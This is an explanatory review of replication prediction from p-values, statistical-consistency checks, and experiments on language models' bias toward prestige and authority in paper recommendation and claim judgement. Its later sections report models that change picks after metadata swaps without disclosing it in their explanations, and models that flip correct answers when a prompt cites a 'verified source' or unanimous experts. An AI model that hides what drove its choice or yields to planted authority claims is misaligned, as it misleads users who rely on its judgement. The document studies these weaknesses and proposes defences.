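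Crossing the threshold for significance only slightly raises the chance that a result will replicate. In the first three fields, moving from p = 0.10 to p = 0.05 adds only 3 to 6 percentage points to the predicted chance. Few studies have strong enough evidence for an 80% chance, and only three of the 18 economics experiments did. The curve for the two most famous journals is the lowest, so their prestige is no reason to trust a result that only just reaches significance, though that curve is based on only 21 experiments.

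A finding can be unlikely to replicate and still probably be true. In medicine, van Zwet and Goodman estimate that a result with p = 0.05 has the right direction 93% of the time, although a repeat would be significant less than 30% of the time. For the same p-value in experimental economics, Vu and Faridani put the chance that the true effect is close to zero at 16%. A failed replication of the same size raises that chance only to 21%, while a successful one cuts it to 2%. In the *Nature* and *Science* experiments, though, that chance is 76% before any replication.

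### How well the forecasts did

Vu and Faridani then compared their forecasts with the results of 70 replications that also had prediction market prices. They adjusted the formula for the replications' larger samples. The table shows the Brier scores (lower is better).

| Field | Forecast from p-value | Prediction market |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental economics | 0.188 | 0.226 |
| Psychology | 0.243 | 0.243 |
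| Social science in *Nature* and *Science* | 0.217 | 0.190 |
| All three, weighted equally | 0.216 | 0.220 |

Vu and Faridani's method did better than the markets in one field, worse in another and equally well in the third. They write that it outperforms the markets, but an overall gap of 0.004 on 70 studies is too small to show that either is better. Matching the markets is still impressive for a method that uses so little information. The p-value forecasts were also well calibrated on average, whereas the markets overestimated the chance of replication. In psychology, however, neither did much better than predicting 50% for every study.

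*Predicting Replication Outcomes* (2021) looked at 103 studies for which prediction markets had forecast whether the result would replicate. It found that a simple rule, predicting success whenever the original p-value was below 0.005, worked nearly as well as the markets, though it was still often wrong.

### What an agent could do with this

An agent could find the test behind a paper's main claim, recompute its p-value, look up the curve for the field, and state a probability of replication. For a psychology finding with p = 0.01, that probability would be 37%. This is more informative than a base rate for the whole field, and it requires one careful reading of the results section.

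The agent must also state the sample size of the replication it has in mind. If a replication has *m* times as many participants as the original study, the true effect measured in standard errors is √*m* times as large. In the invented field, quadrupling the sample raises the chance of replicating a result with p = 0.05 from 0.57 to 0.71. SCORE's replications had a median sample of 545, compared with 206 in the original studies, so SCORE's 49% success rate isn't directly comparable with the percentages for same-sized replications.

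### Where the method may fail

Vu and Faridani didn't test their method on SCORE's replications. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, which reported those replications, didn't look for predictors of success, but its data are open. The nearest attempt is *Heterogeneity in the Replicability of Psychological and Social Sciences*, which applied z-curve to 222 findings from two large replication projects, one of which appears to be SCORE. Z-curve is a related method that also corrects for the selection of significant results. It predicted that 68% of the findings would replicate, but only about 43% did, even though many replications used larger samples than the originals.

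That failure doesn't carry over directly to z-curve, which gives just-significant results a 54% chance of replicating, more than double Vu and Faridani's estimates. But it casts doubt on an assumption both methods share, that the true effect is the same in the replication as in the original. One of the original studies found that plumbing firms chose names beginning with "A" or a number to come first in the Yellow Pages. By the 2020 replication, customers were searching on Google. Among results more than 6 standard errors from zero, 21 of 24 close replications succeeded, compared with 6 of 12 that differed more from the original. Two language models had judged which replications were close.

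Even in a direct test on SCORE, the outcomes to be predicted would be noisy. *Evaluation of replication success* (van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás, 2026) found that one original study and one replication of typical size often aren't enough to tell whether a finding replicated.

P-hacking, which means trying several analyses and reporting the one that gives the smallest p-value, is another threat. Vu and Faridani point out that nudging a p-value from 0.06 to 0.049 hardly matters, since results with those two p-values have nearly the same chance of replicating. Heavier p-hacking matters more, because someone who runs 20 independent tests of effects that don't exist has an 18% chance of getting at least one p-value below 0.01. The formula would give that result the same chance of replicating as a result with the same p-value obtained without p-hacking.

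Many claims have no p-value, and most machine-learning papers report benchmark scores without a significance test. An agent can sometimes calculate the p-value itself. Suppose a new program for finding duplicate patient records classifies 96% of 1,000 pairs correctly, and an older program gets 95% of a different 1,000. The difference is 1.1 standard errors, so p is about 0.28, which gives little reason to prefer the new program. To turn that p-value into a chance of replication, the agent would need a curve for computer science, and none of these studies provides one.

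### Checking whether the numbers fit together

The forecast depends on the reported p-value being correct, but an author can mistype or invent it. Simple software can catch some of these errors by checking a paper's numbers against each other.

Statcheck, which Nuijten and colleagues developed, searches a paper's text for results in a standard format. *Fidelity of Statistical Reporting in 10 Years of Cyber Security User Studies* (2020) describes how it extracts the test statistic, the degrees of freedom (roughly, the amount of data behind the test) and the reported p-value, then recomputes the p-value from the first two. Suppose a paper reports "t(40) = 1.80, p = .03". A t-statistic of 1.80 with 40 degrees of freedom gives a two-sided p-value of 0.08, so the result isn't significant. A one-sided test, which counts only one direction, would give 0.04, which still doesn't match the reported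 value.

Statcheck flags some correct p-values and misses some wrong ones. Researchers who run many tests often correct their p-values upward, and *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm* (2016) points out that statcheck is likely to flag these correct values as mistakes. It would also pass a paper that left out a necessary correction. *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker* (2024) adds that the program misses most published results because it reads so few formats, and recommends against using it. That advice seems too strong for an agent that treats a flag as a reason to reread the passage. A language model could also find results in tables and unusual formats and use code to recalculate the p-values, provided it copies the numbers correctly. But an agent shouldn't trust a paper more because it has no flags, since statcheck may not have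 read any of its results.

GRIM, a test devised by Nicholas Brown and James Heathers, checks whether a reported mean is possible given the sample size. If 25 people each give a whole-number rating, their total is a whole number, so their mean must be a multiple of 1/25, or 0.04. A paper that reports a mean of 3.47 must contain a mistake, because a total of 86 gives 3.44 and a total of 87 gives 3.48. An invented mean for 25 people would fail this check about three times in four. The test catches fewer errors as samples grow, and with 100 or more people, any mean reported to two decimal places is possible.

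## An experiment that swapped the prestige of papers shown to AI models

High citation counts and famous journals are poor predictors of whether a finding will replicate, at least in the fields SCORE covered. A research agent may rely on them anyway. Asking the agent how it chose isn't a reliable check, because its explanation may leave out what influenced it. In a counterfactual test, researchers change a source's metadata but not its content and check whether the agent's choice changes. The flip rate is the share of choices that change.

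Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on eight models in *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*. They collected 1,250 computer science papers, 50 on each of 25 topics, mixing highly cited papers with obscure and recent ones. They then wrote 250 research questions and matched each with ten candidate papers: three top-tier, three mid-tier, two low-tier and two "emerging" papers from 2024 to 2026. The model saw each paper's title, abstract, venue, year and citation count, and its authors' names, affiliations and h-indices. It had to recommend one of the ten and explain why in two or three sentences.

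Every question came in three versions. The original version showed the real metadata. The swapped version exchanged the metadata of high-prestige and low-prestige papers. The inflated version gave mid-tier papers elite venues and affiliations, h-indices of 50 to 80, and three to five times their real citation counts. The titles, abstracts and order of the candidates were the same in all three versions.

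### One set of candidates

One question was which techniques improve sentiment analysis for product reviews with conflicting opinions. The table shows the results for three of its ten candidate papers. The researchers devised the prestige score, which combines five signals and ranges from 0 to 1.

| Paper | Version | Venue | Citations | Highest author h-index | Prestige score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
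| A: further training of the BERT language model for sentiment analysis | Original | NAACL | 767 | 167 | 0.912 |
| | Swapped | Appl. Comput. Eng. | 60 | 7 | 0.157 |
| B: sentiment analysis with BERT | Original | Appl. Comput. Eng. | 60 | 7 | 0.157 |
| | Swapped | NAACL | 767 | 167 | 0.912 |
| C: sentiment analysis with large language models | Original | EMNLP | 22 | 4 | 0.373 |
| | Inflated | EMNLP | 110 | 77 | 0.737 |

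NAACL and EMNLP are leading conferences on language processing. If a model recommends paper A in the original version and paper B or any other candidate in the swapped one, that counts as a flip, even if the new choice's metadata never changed.

### How often the picks changed

The swap changed 39.2% of picks and inflation changed 21.7%. The models differed widely.

| Model | Changed after swap | Changed after inflation | Difference (points) |
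|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4 | 22.4% | 12.4% | 10.0 |
| claude-sonnet-4-6 | 24.8% | 11.6% | 13.2 |
| gemini-3-flash-preview | 26.9% | 15.5% | 11.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 33.2% | 14.0% | 19.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 41.9% | 35.4% | 6.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 49.7% | 22.0% | 27.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 51.6% | 28.8% | 22.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.2% | 35.2% | 28.0 |
| All eight | 39.2% | 21.7% | 17.5 |

The three frontier models, the most capable commercial ones in the test, changed their picks least often. A smaller OpenAI model, gpt-4o-mini, changed its pick 37.6% of the time, so the frontier models' consistency seems to come from capability rather than from which company made them. The swap's effect also varied by topic, changing 15.7% of picks for questions about attention mechanisms and 57.8% for questions about text summarization.

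### How much of the flip rate is chance

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Suppose a model is shown the same ten papers many times, and it picks one of them in 75% of runs and another in the other 25%. Two runs will then disagree 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 37.5% of the time even if nobody changes the metadata, which is almost exactly the headline figure.

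Jinadu and colleagues used each model's default settings, which leave this randomness on. They report no second run of the original version, which would have needed only 6,000 more answers and shown how often picks change by chance. Without that run, readers can't separate the effect of prestige from chance in the 39.2%.

The inflated version gives a rough upper limit on how many picks changed by chance, since its changes include both chance and any effect of the inflation. Unless inflation made the models' picks more consistent, chance alone changed at most 21.7% of picks, so the swap accounts for at least 17.5 percentage points of the changes. DeepSeek-R1 looks very responsive to prestige after the swap, but its picks changed almost as often after inflation, so it may be erratic.

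The kinds of papers the models chose provide a second estimate. Top-tier papers received 52.1% of picks with their real metadata and 32.5% after the swap. Chance can't explain that drop, because across thousands of answers, random variation would move about as many picks toward top-tier papers as away from them. So swapping the metadata must have changed at least 19.6% of picks. Together, the two estimates suggest that prestige alone decided somewhere between a fifth and two-fifths of the recommendations.

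The abstracts also influenced the models' picks. After the swap, low-tier papers displayed the metadata of top-tier ones, yet they received only 20.2% of picks, which matches their share of the candidates. Top-tier papers with poor metadata still got slightly more than their 30% share. Perhaps their abstracts were better, or the models recognized well-known papers from their titles.

### Which way the picks moved

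If models follow prestige, their changed picks should usually go to papers that display more of it. This happened with 68.2% of changed picks after prestige was inflated, but with only 40.9% after it was swapped, which is significantly less than half. Jinadu and colleagues explain that the swap scrambles prestige across the whole set of papers, which scatters the changed picks.

Half may be the wrong benchmark, though. Most original picks were top-tier papers, so if the researchers compared each new pick with the prestige the old pick originally displayed, there was more room to move down than up. The researchers don't make clear whether they scored the old pick by its original or altered metadata. The fall in top-tier picks doesn't depend on this choice, so it is better evidence that the models followed prestige.

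Inflation had a surprisingly small effect. Models picked an inflated paper 27.1% of the time, compared with 25.6% by chance. The study describes inflation as altering a single candidate, but a chance rate of 25.6% implies that two or three of the ten candidates had inflated metadata. Qwen 2.5 picked inflated papers 36.5% of the time, while gpt-5.4 and claude-sonnet-4-6 picked them 23.6% of the time, less than chance.

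Those two models may still have responded to the inflation. Mid-tier papers initially received only 20.8% of picks while making up 30% of candidates, so a paper could gain from inflation and still be picked less often than chance. A better test is to compare how often models picked the same papers before and after inflation. Across all eight models, the mid-tier share rose only from 20.8% to 22.8%, which suggests that someone who faked a few papers' metadata would gain little on average.

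### Newer models and a fairer comparison

In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models, including the newer GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.7-Flash, on searches for products, hotels and academic papers. By "source" they mean the website that hosts an item, such as arXiv, which accepts papers that haven't been peer reviewed. They let each model search the web and worked out which sites it tended to favor among results that met the same requirements. They then took pairs of these results, one from a favored site and one from a disfavored site, and swapped their web addresses and site names, leaving the rest of the text unchanged.

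Each paper appeared under both labels and in both positions, so random variation was equally likely to favor either label. All 12 models still selected papers more often under the favored label, by 8.8 to 21.4 percentage points. The difference was 14.1 points for GPT-5.6-Luna and 13.5 for Gemini-3.7-Flash. These figures compare sites that a model already favored with sites that it disfavored, so a random pair of sites would probably show a smaller gap.

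Every model favored arXiv, which ranks lowest on the venue scale that Jinadu and colleagues used, so the preference isn't simply for prestige. Familiarity may explain it better, because many of the questions concerned machine learning, where researchers routinely post their work on arXiv.

### Which signals had the most influence

To combine the signals into one prestige score, Jinadu and colleagues used this formula:

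$$\text{score} = 0.35\,v + 0.29\,h_{\text{median}} + 0.19\,h_{\text{max}} + 0.14\,c + 0.03\,a$$

Here *v* is the venue's prestige, *h* is the median or highest h-index among the authors, *c* is the citation count and *a* is the prestige of the authors' institutions. Each signal is scaled from 0 to 1 relative to other papers on the same topic.

The weights come from a pilot on three small models (Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B). Each model saw ten entries with the same title and abstract but different metadata, and a regression estimated how much each signal raised an entry's chance of selection. Venue had the largest effect, and affiliation had almost none after controlling for the other signals. Jinadu and colleagues suggest that venue had more influence because venue names are short and often appear near praise in training text, whereas an h-index is only a number.

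These weights may not apply to frontier models, which the pilot left out. Even for the small models, the regression fit poorly, scoring 0.033 on a scale where 0 means the signals predict nothing. But the flip rates don't depend on the weights, and the ranking of signals was the same in all three models.

A single ranking of venues by prestige also ignores the subject of the paper. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave 12 models pairs of papers with equivalent content and different venue names, and asked which they would recommend for a seminar. Models picked the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for health papers but only 19% of the time for computer vision papers. They also preferred a computational linguistics conference for work on language and a computer vision conference for work on images. These choices seem to reflect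 which venues have the relevant expertise more than how famous they are. There were odd exceptions, such as models ranking *Symmetry*, a physics and mathematics journal, above a translation conference for papers on language.

Khan and colleagues found stronger preferences in larger models, while the largest models in Jinadu and colleagues' test changed their choices least when the prestige was swapped. Both results can be right. When the content is equivalent, a model can base its choice only on the venue name, and larger models have more information about venues. A more capable model can also get more from the abstracts when they differ, and so rely less on the venue.

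### Telling a model to ignore prestige

The results so far from Jinadu and colleagues pool responses to three sets of instructions. The neutral instruction was to choose the paper that best addresses the question. The mild one added that the model should not consider author fame, institutional prestige, h-index or citation counts. The strong one was to ignore all prestige signals and judge only from the abstract.

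The strong instruction cut flips after a swap from 44.2% to 31.4% but barely changed flips after inflation (21.8% to 21.0%). Jinadu and colleagues conclude from this that prompting doesn't protect against inflated metadata. However, if most flips after inflation happen by chance, no instruction about prestige could remove them. Subtracting the inflation figures as before leaves 22.4 points under the neutral instruction and 10.4 under the strong one, so the strong instruction may have removed about half of the influence of prestige.

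The mild instruction hardly helped, and 41.9% of picks still changed. In the three frontier models, picks changed more often: the rate rose from 21.2% to 26.0% for gpt-5.4, from 27.6% to 32.0% for gemini-3-flash-preview, and from 26.4% to 28.8% for claude-sonnet-4-6. None of these increases is statistically significant alone, but the three together are (p = 0.02).

The two instructions differ in more than tone, so the results don't show that gentle wording backfires. Only the strong one mentions venue, which was the strongest signal in the pilot. A model could follow the mild instruction exactly and still use the venue, and might even rely on it more once the other signals were off limits. A fair test of wording would name the same signals in both instructions.

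The strong instruction reduced mentions of prestige more than it reduced the effect of prestige on models' picks. The share of explanations that mentioned prestige fell by three-quarters, from 31.6% to 7.6%, while the flip rate fell by less than a third. Part of this gap is to be expected, because the instruction also told models to base their explanations only on the research. The researchers' keyword search also counted words such as "recent", which needn't refer to prestige. Still, gpt-5.4 mentioned prestige in only 8.3% of its explanations but changed 22.4% of its picks after a swap. Users can't tell from an agent's explanation whether prestige affected its choice.

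Khan and colleagues found something similar with news. They asked models to choose between articles from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets, and told them not to favor any outlet. The instruction did little to reduce the models' preference for left-leaning and centrist outlets and sometimes increased it.

Removing the metadata is a more direct remedy. When Song and colleagues hid website names and addresses from search results, the gap between favored and disfavored sites shrank by an average of about 12 points across all three kinds of search. An agent could judge relevance from titles and abstracts alone, then look at the venue in a separate step, where its designers can control how much weight the venue gets.

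### Bias or sound inference

Jinadu and colleagues count any change that metadata causes in the model's answer as bias, because the user asked for the most relevant paper and the model changed its answer for another reason without disclosing it. They would make an exception if the user had asked for highly cited work. The bias could also reinforce itself, since papers that agents recommend will attract more readers and citations, which will make agents more likely to recommend them. New researchers and small institutions would lose out even when their work is just as good.

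One defense of the models is that they saw only abstracts, which contain the authors' claims and almost no evidence for them. A careful person choosing between two abstracts might also check where the papers appeared. Shi and colleagues found that using prestige to rerank search results can even improve their relevance. And the experiment gave the models false information. Someone who wrongly believes that a paper appeared at NAACL isn't reasoning badly by giving it some credit for that.

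A flip rate can't settle this dispute, because tie-breaks and serious mistakes both count as flips. If two papers answer a question equally well, even a very weak signal is a good enough reason to choose one. The three sentiment papers in the table cover similar topics, so a rational reader might switch between them when the metadata changed. The answer depends on how much relevance a model will give up to choose a paper from a source it favors.

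Song and colleagues measured something close to this. They looked at pairs of search results in which one met all the same requirements as the other plus one more, and counted only the cases where the model selected exactly one of them. When both results came from neutral sites, models chose the worse one 19% of the time. This rose to 68% when the worse result came from a favored site and the better one from a disfavored site, and fell to 2% when the sites were reversed. These are medians across models and all three kinds of search. The pages were ordinary search results and may have differed in other ways, but the gap is far too large for tie-breaking to explain.

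Another of their experiments supports the idea that models use the source to fill in missing facts. When shoppers asked for an item below a certain price and the listings omitted the price, models sometimes reasoned that a favored retailer is usually cheap. When the same suitable price was added to both listings, the five models tested chose the favored retailer's product 3 to 28 points less often. Telling the models that the website had no bearing on price made almost no difference. If paper recommendations work the same way, giving an agent more of each paper should reduce its reliance on venue more than a warning would.

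### What acceptance at a conference is worth

Whether the inference is sound depends on how much a venue's decision reveals. Dougherty and Horne describe a 2014 NeurIPS experiment in which two committees judged the same papers. Its organizers, Cortes and Lawrence (2021), report in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* that the committees disagreed on 43 of 166. In a larger repeat in 2021, the committees disagreed on 23.0% of 882 papers, according to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023).

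In 2021, 50.6% of the papers that one committee accepted were ones the other rejected. The other committee also accepted 14.9% of the papers that the first rejected. Acceptance by one committee therefore has a likelihood ratio of

$$\frac{0.494}{0.149} \approx 3.3$$

as evidence that a second committee would accept the same paper. It raises the probability from the overall acceptance rate of 22.7% to 49.4%.

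That is a stronger signal than most of those in SCORE, but it predicts another committee's opinion. The second committee makes mistakes too, so acceptance is probably better evidence of whatever quality reviewers can recognize than of that committee's opinion. It is probably weaker evidence that a paper's results are correct, because reviewers also reward novelty and seldom rerun the code.

An agent also can't see which papers a conference rejected. A paper that exists only as a preprint may have failed review, or its authors may have finished it last week or never submitted it anywhere. The labels "NeurIPS" and "preprint" in search results are therefore likely to be less informative than knowing whether a paper was accepted or rejected.

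Distinctions among accepted papers are nearly useless. In 2021, the two committees chose 29 and 25 papers for special presentations and agreed on only three. Cortes and Lawrence found almost no correlation (0.05) between the review scores of papers accepted in 2014 and their later citations, though scores did predict citations for rejected papers. They conclude that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. An agent can treat acceptance as modest evidence that a paper isn't poor, but shouldn't trust a paper more because the conference gave it a special presentation.

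### When reviewers know where a paper comes from

Reviewers in the 2021 experiment didn't see authors' names, so acceptance there depends less on fame than it otherwise would. Jinadu and colleagues point to an experiment by Tomkins and colleagues (2017) that found prestige effects among human reviewers. AI reviewers also show these effects. In *When AI reviews science*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT 5.1 and Gemini 2.5 score 100 papers submitted to ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference. They removed identifying details from the manuscripts, then added one sentence to the prompt saying the paper came from either a world-leading lab or a lesser-known institution.

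Attributing a paper to the famous lab raised its score by an average of 0.25 points on a scale from 0 to 10, while attributing it to the lesser-known institution lowered it by 0.72. The drop appeared at every level of quality, from rejected papers to those the conference had chosen for talks. These are averages across many papers, so random variation in individual scores largely cancels out.

Affiliation had almost no weight in Jinadu and colleagues' pilot, where models had to infer an institution's standing from its name and could use other signals. In this experiment, the prompt stated the institution's standing and gave no other signal of prestige. A model may also have read that statement as a hint that origin should affect the score, so an ordinary affiliation line would probably have less effect.

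Even so, the penalty is harder to defend than a preference between two abstracts, because the models could read the manuscript and had less need to guess its quality from where it was written. Such a guess would probably also be poor, since Wu and colleagues' estimates for psychology papers showed no relationship between the prestige of an author's university and replicability.

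## AuthorityBench: how an attached citation changes what a model believes

Besides choosing among papers, an agent has to decide which claims to believe on the pages it opens. Many of those claims have a citation attached, and *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) tests how the citation affects that decision. Its benchmark, AuthorityBench, takes 110,282 claims from four existing datasets covering general knowledge, science, law and medicine. About half the claims are true. Pairing claims with both real and fabricated citations gives 220,564 prompts, and each claim also appears without a citation for comparison.

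### One claim, with and without a citation

A citation in AuthorityBench consists of an author, a venue and a year. The examples below are invented, but they follow the benchmark's design.

| Citation | True claim | False claim |
|---|---|---|
| None | Plants absorb carbon dioxide for photosynthesis. | Plants absorb nitrogen for photosynthesis. |
| Real | According to Colquhoun (*Royal Society Open Science*, 2017), plants absorb carbon dioxide for photosynthesis. | According to Colquhoun (*Royal Society Open Science*, 2017), plants absorb nitrogen for photosynthesis. |
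| Fabricated | According to Varnholt et al. (*Nature*, 2014), plants absorb carbon dioxide for photosynthesis. | According to Varnholt et al. (*Nature*, 2014), plants absorb nitrogen for photosynthesis. |

Three small models answered the full set of prompts, and four others answered a balanced sample of 15,000. Another model, Qwen3-8B, was told whether each claim was true and then judged whether each response was a hallucination, meaning it contained false information.

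A fabricated citation raised the error rate on true claims in all seven models, by 3 to 22 percentage points. The table shows error rates on the 15,000-prompt sample. For the three smallest models, the published increases differ by up to one percentage point from those calculated from the table.

| Model | True claim, no citation | True claim, fabricated citation | False claim, no citation |
|---|---|---|---|
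| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.8% | 43.8% | 39.9% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 17.6% | 37.3% | 21.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.1% | 47.1% | 17.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 12.5% | 22.7% | 11.2% |
| Phi-4 Mini | 35.9% | 40.6% | 21.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 20.0% | 24.1% | 42.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.0% | 16.3% | 19.4% |

Fabricated citations on false claims lowered the error rates of Llama, Claude and GPT by 6.5 to 13.9 points and raised those of Phi-4 and the two Gemma models by up to 4.6 points. DeepSeek's error rate barely changed.

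Khurana and colleagues write that every model does worst when a true claim has a fabricated citation, but their own figures contradict this. Gemma 3 4B made errors on 24.1% of those prompts, compared with 42.2% of false claims with no citation, and DeepSeek also did worse on uncited false claims. Even without the uncited prompts, their statement is wrong, because fabricated citations raised Gemma 3's error rate on false claims even further.

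### Doubting a claim because its citation looks false

With citations attached, Llama, Claude and GPT made more errors on true claims and fewer on false ones, which suggests that the citations made them less likely to accept a claim of either kind. Khurana and colleagues describe the errors on true claims as a failure of reasoning "under authority pressure", but a model that deferred to citations would accept more claims of both kinds, so it would make fewer errors on true claims and more on false ones.

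Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, rejected 32% of true claims and 83% of false ones when they had no citation, assuming every error was a wrong verdict. With fabricated citations, it rejected 47% and about 90%. A rejection became weaker evidence that a claim was false, with its likelihood ratio falling from 2.6 to 1.9, but an acceptance became stronger evidence that a claim was true, with its likelihood ratio rising from about 4 to 5. The model had raised its standard for accepting any claim, more than it had lost knowledge.

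Whether that counts as hallucinating depends on what the model wrote. It might confirm that plants absorb carbon dioxide and add that it can't find the paper by Varnholt, which would be ideal. It might decline to judge the claim without the paper, which is cautious but unhelpful. Or it might falsely say that plants don't absorb carbon dioxide. The judge could only answer yes or no, so the error rate doesn't distinguish a flat denial from doubt. Two researchers also labeled 1,500 responses, and the reported agreement was high (a Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect). This suggests the labels are consistent, but it doesn't show how many of the errors were denials.

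Some suspicion is also reasonable, because on the open web a claim with an invented citation is probably more likely to be false than other claims. AuthorityBench attaches fabricated citations to true and false claims equally often, so a model that learned this pattern elsewhere will score worse. A fabricated citation is a good reason for a model to doubt a claim when it doesn't know the answer, but a weak reason to deny a fact it already knows.

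An earlier benchmark, *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies* (Mao, Kaushik and colleagues, 2026), found behavior much closer to deference. It used only false claims, such as "Experts at PopCulture.com claim that The Backstreet Boys formed in 1998." Adding a randomly chosen source raised GPT-4o-mini's error rate from 24% to 64%. The judge couldn't look up sources, and the researchers told it to assess the claim instead of the citation when it couldn't confirm the latter. Newer models may be more suspicious, but the two benchmarks also used different prompts and judges, so comparing them can't establish a trend.

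### Real citations that don't support the claim

In AuthorityBench, a "real" citation refers to a publication that exists, whether or not it supports the claim. Colquhoun's paper in the example above is real, but it is about p-values. By design, half of the benchmark's citations come from a different field than the claim.

The general knowledge claims come from Wikipedia and had no academic citations, so the researchers borrowed authors, venues and years from the other three fields. A true statement about a pop group might cite a medical paper. Both the "real" and "fabricated" conditions in this field therefore use false attributions, and comparing them can't show whether it matters that a citation is genuine.

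Real citations also increased errors on true claims in six of the seven models. Khurana and colleagues conclude that citations do harm whether or not they are fabricated, but the mismatches between citations and claims make that conclusion doubtful. The benchmark provides little evidence about what happens when a citation supports its claim, which is what an agent should usually find in a careful paper.

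General knowledge also produced the highest error rates, with Llama and Claude both wrong on more than 77% of true claims that had fabricated citations. Poor fit may have contributed, even though those figures don't involve the borrowed citations. In law, DeepSeek's error rate was 7% when the citation came from the same field and 36% when it didn't. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) found a similar effect with meaningless statements attributed to either a scientist or a spiritual leader. Models found the spiritual leader less credible when he used the vocabulary of physics. But poor fit can't explain everything, because Claude Haiku's error rate was almost the same whichever field the citation came from.

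The position of the citation also mattered. Opening with "According to" and the source was usually the riskiest format, while giving only an author and year was the safest in six of seven models. A designer could have the agent assess a claim before it sees the citation, then check the citation separately.

### Why a famous journal made no difference

AuthorityBench sorts venues into four levels of prestige. Error rates for fabricated citations differed by only 0.5 to 3.7 points between levels, with no steady trend in any model. A fictitious paper attributed to *Nature* had about the same effect as one attributed to an obscure journal. Yet when Jinadu and colleagues had models pick one paper out of ten, venue influenced their choice more than any other signal.

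A weak signal can matter more when a model chooses between papers than when it judges whether a claim is true. Suppose a famous venue adds 0.2 to a model's log-odds. If the model is already 95.3% sure that a claim is true, its confidence rises to 96.1% and its verdict stays the same. If it is choosing between two equally relevant papers, the same increase raises its chance of picking the one from the famous venue from 50% to 55%. A model that always chooses the highest-scoring paper would pick that one every time.

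Research on models that grade other models' answers supports this explanation. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) found that models favor length and an authoritative tone more strongly when they compare two answers side by side than when they score each answer alone. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found that models seldom declared a tie even when two answers were equally good by design, so a model that has to pick a winner will use whatever other difference it can find.

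The result for prestige may also hide a real effect, because Khurana and colleagues don't report it separately for true and false claims. If a famous journal made models more trusting, they would make fewer errors on true claims and more on false ones, and the average error rate could stay flat. Comparing how often models accepted each claim would show whether this happened.

### When sources disagree

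Schuster and colleagues found, in tests with invented people and organisations, that models respond to the type of source when two sources conflict. They put each pair of conflicting statements into two tables and recorded the probability that a model assigned to each answer. They did this first without sources, then with the tables attributed to different types of source, for example one to a government agency and the other to a social media user. They showed each pair in both orders, so table order couldn't produce the result.

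The preference for governments and newspapers over individuals held in 11 of the 13 models. All 13 favored newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers. Academic titles, age and gender had only weak effects. Some preference for official records is sensible here, because the facts were invented and the models could judge them only by their source. Most models still chose an answer when the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", even though nothing in the tables showed which answer was correct.

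Letting repetition influence an answer is harder to defend. Schuster and colleagues set one government source against social media in three ways and measured how far the models' answers shifted from a baseline with one source of each type.

| Evidence against the government source | Average shift in answer probability |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with a copy of the same table | 33.9 points |
| Two users, both named above a single table | 6.2 points |
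| One user, with the table shown twice | 30.0 points |

An ideal reader would give some weight to a second independent user and none to a second copy from the same user. The models did nearly the opposite, barely changing their preference for the government when two users shared one table but reversing it when one user's table appeared twice. For a research agent, this means ten websites copying one press release could outweigh the official record that contradicts it.

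Telling models to assess the sources and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original preferences. The researchers got better results by fine-tuning Gemma 3 4B to give the same answer when a table appeared twice as the original model gave when it appeared once. When an unattributed table was repeated against a government source, this training combined with an instruction to consider credibility cut the effect of repetition from 45.9 points to 9.6. The model also kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source. The training used only newspapers and private individuals, so the improvement carried over to new types of source, but the test still used neat tables of invented facts. An agent could also remove duplicates before reading, but copied web pages are harder to detect because their wording often differs.

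### Answers attributed to experts

A prompt can also attribute an answer to experts without citing any publication. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) gave four models yes-or-no questions with a sentence such as "I asked 9 domain experts the same question and they all answered NO." Other prompts attributed the answer to friends or other language models instead. The attributed answer was right only half the time for each kind of source.

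When all nine experts gave the same wrong answer on a reading comprehension test, models repeated it 36.5% of the time. They repeated it 16.0% of the time when it came from other language models. Models got roughly 11% of these questions wrong without any advice, so experts had a large effect on their answers and other language models had little. Friends had about as much influence as other language models. On moral questions, where the models were less accurate to begin with, they followed wrong experts 63.9% of the time.

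Deferring to nine experts who agree isn't foolish in itself, since real experts who agreed would be strong evidence, but these experts exist only in a sentence that anyone could have typed. Even a vague credential has some effect. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), models went along with a wrong group 13.3% of the time, and 23.5% of the time when the group had a safety credential.

### "According to the verified source"

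In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) tested how the wording of an endorsement affects a model's answers. They asked eight models trivia questions with two possible answers, then repeated each question with a note endorsing the wrong answer. When the note read "According to the verified source, the answer is" followed by the wrong answer, seven of the models changed 45% to 88% of their correct answers. Gemini-3.1-Pro changed only 0.6%, so this weakness isn't inevitable.

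The researchers also varied the note's wording in tests of the five open-weight models. A hedged note ("One source suggests") always changed the fewest answers, and one mentioning a verified source changed the most. Gemma-4 gave the wrong answer about 13% of the time with hedged wording, 21% with an assertive note that named no source, and 67% with the strongest attribution. Asked in which century Louis IV and Louis V ruled France, Qwen3.5 correctly answered the 10th with no note and with every weaker note, but switched to the 11th when the note cited a verified source. Anyone can write "verified" on the open web, so a research assistant should give the word almost no weight there.

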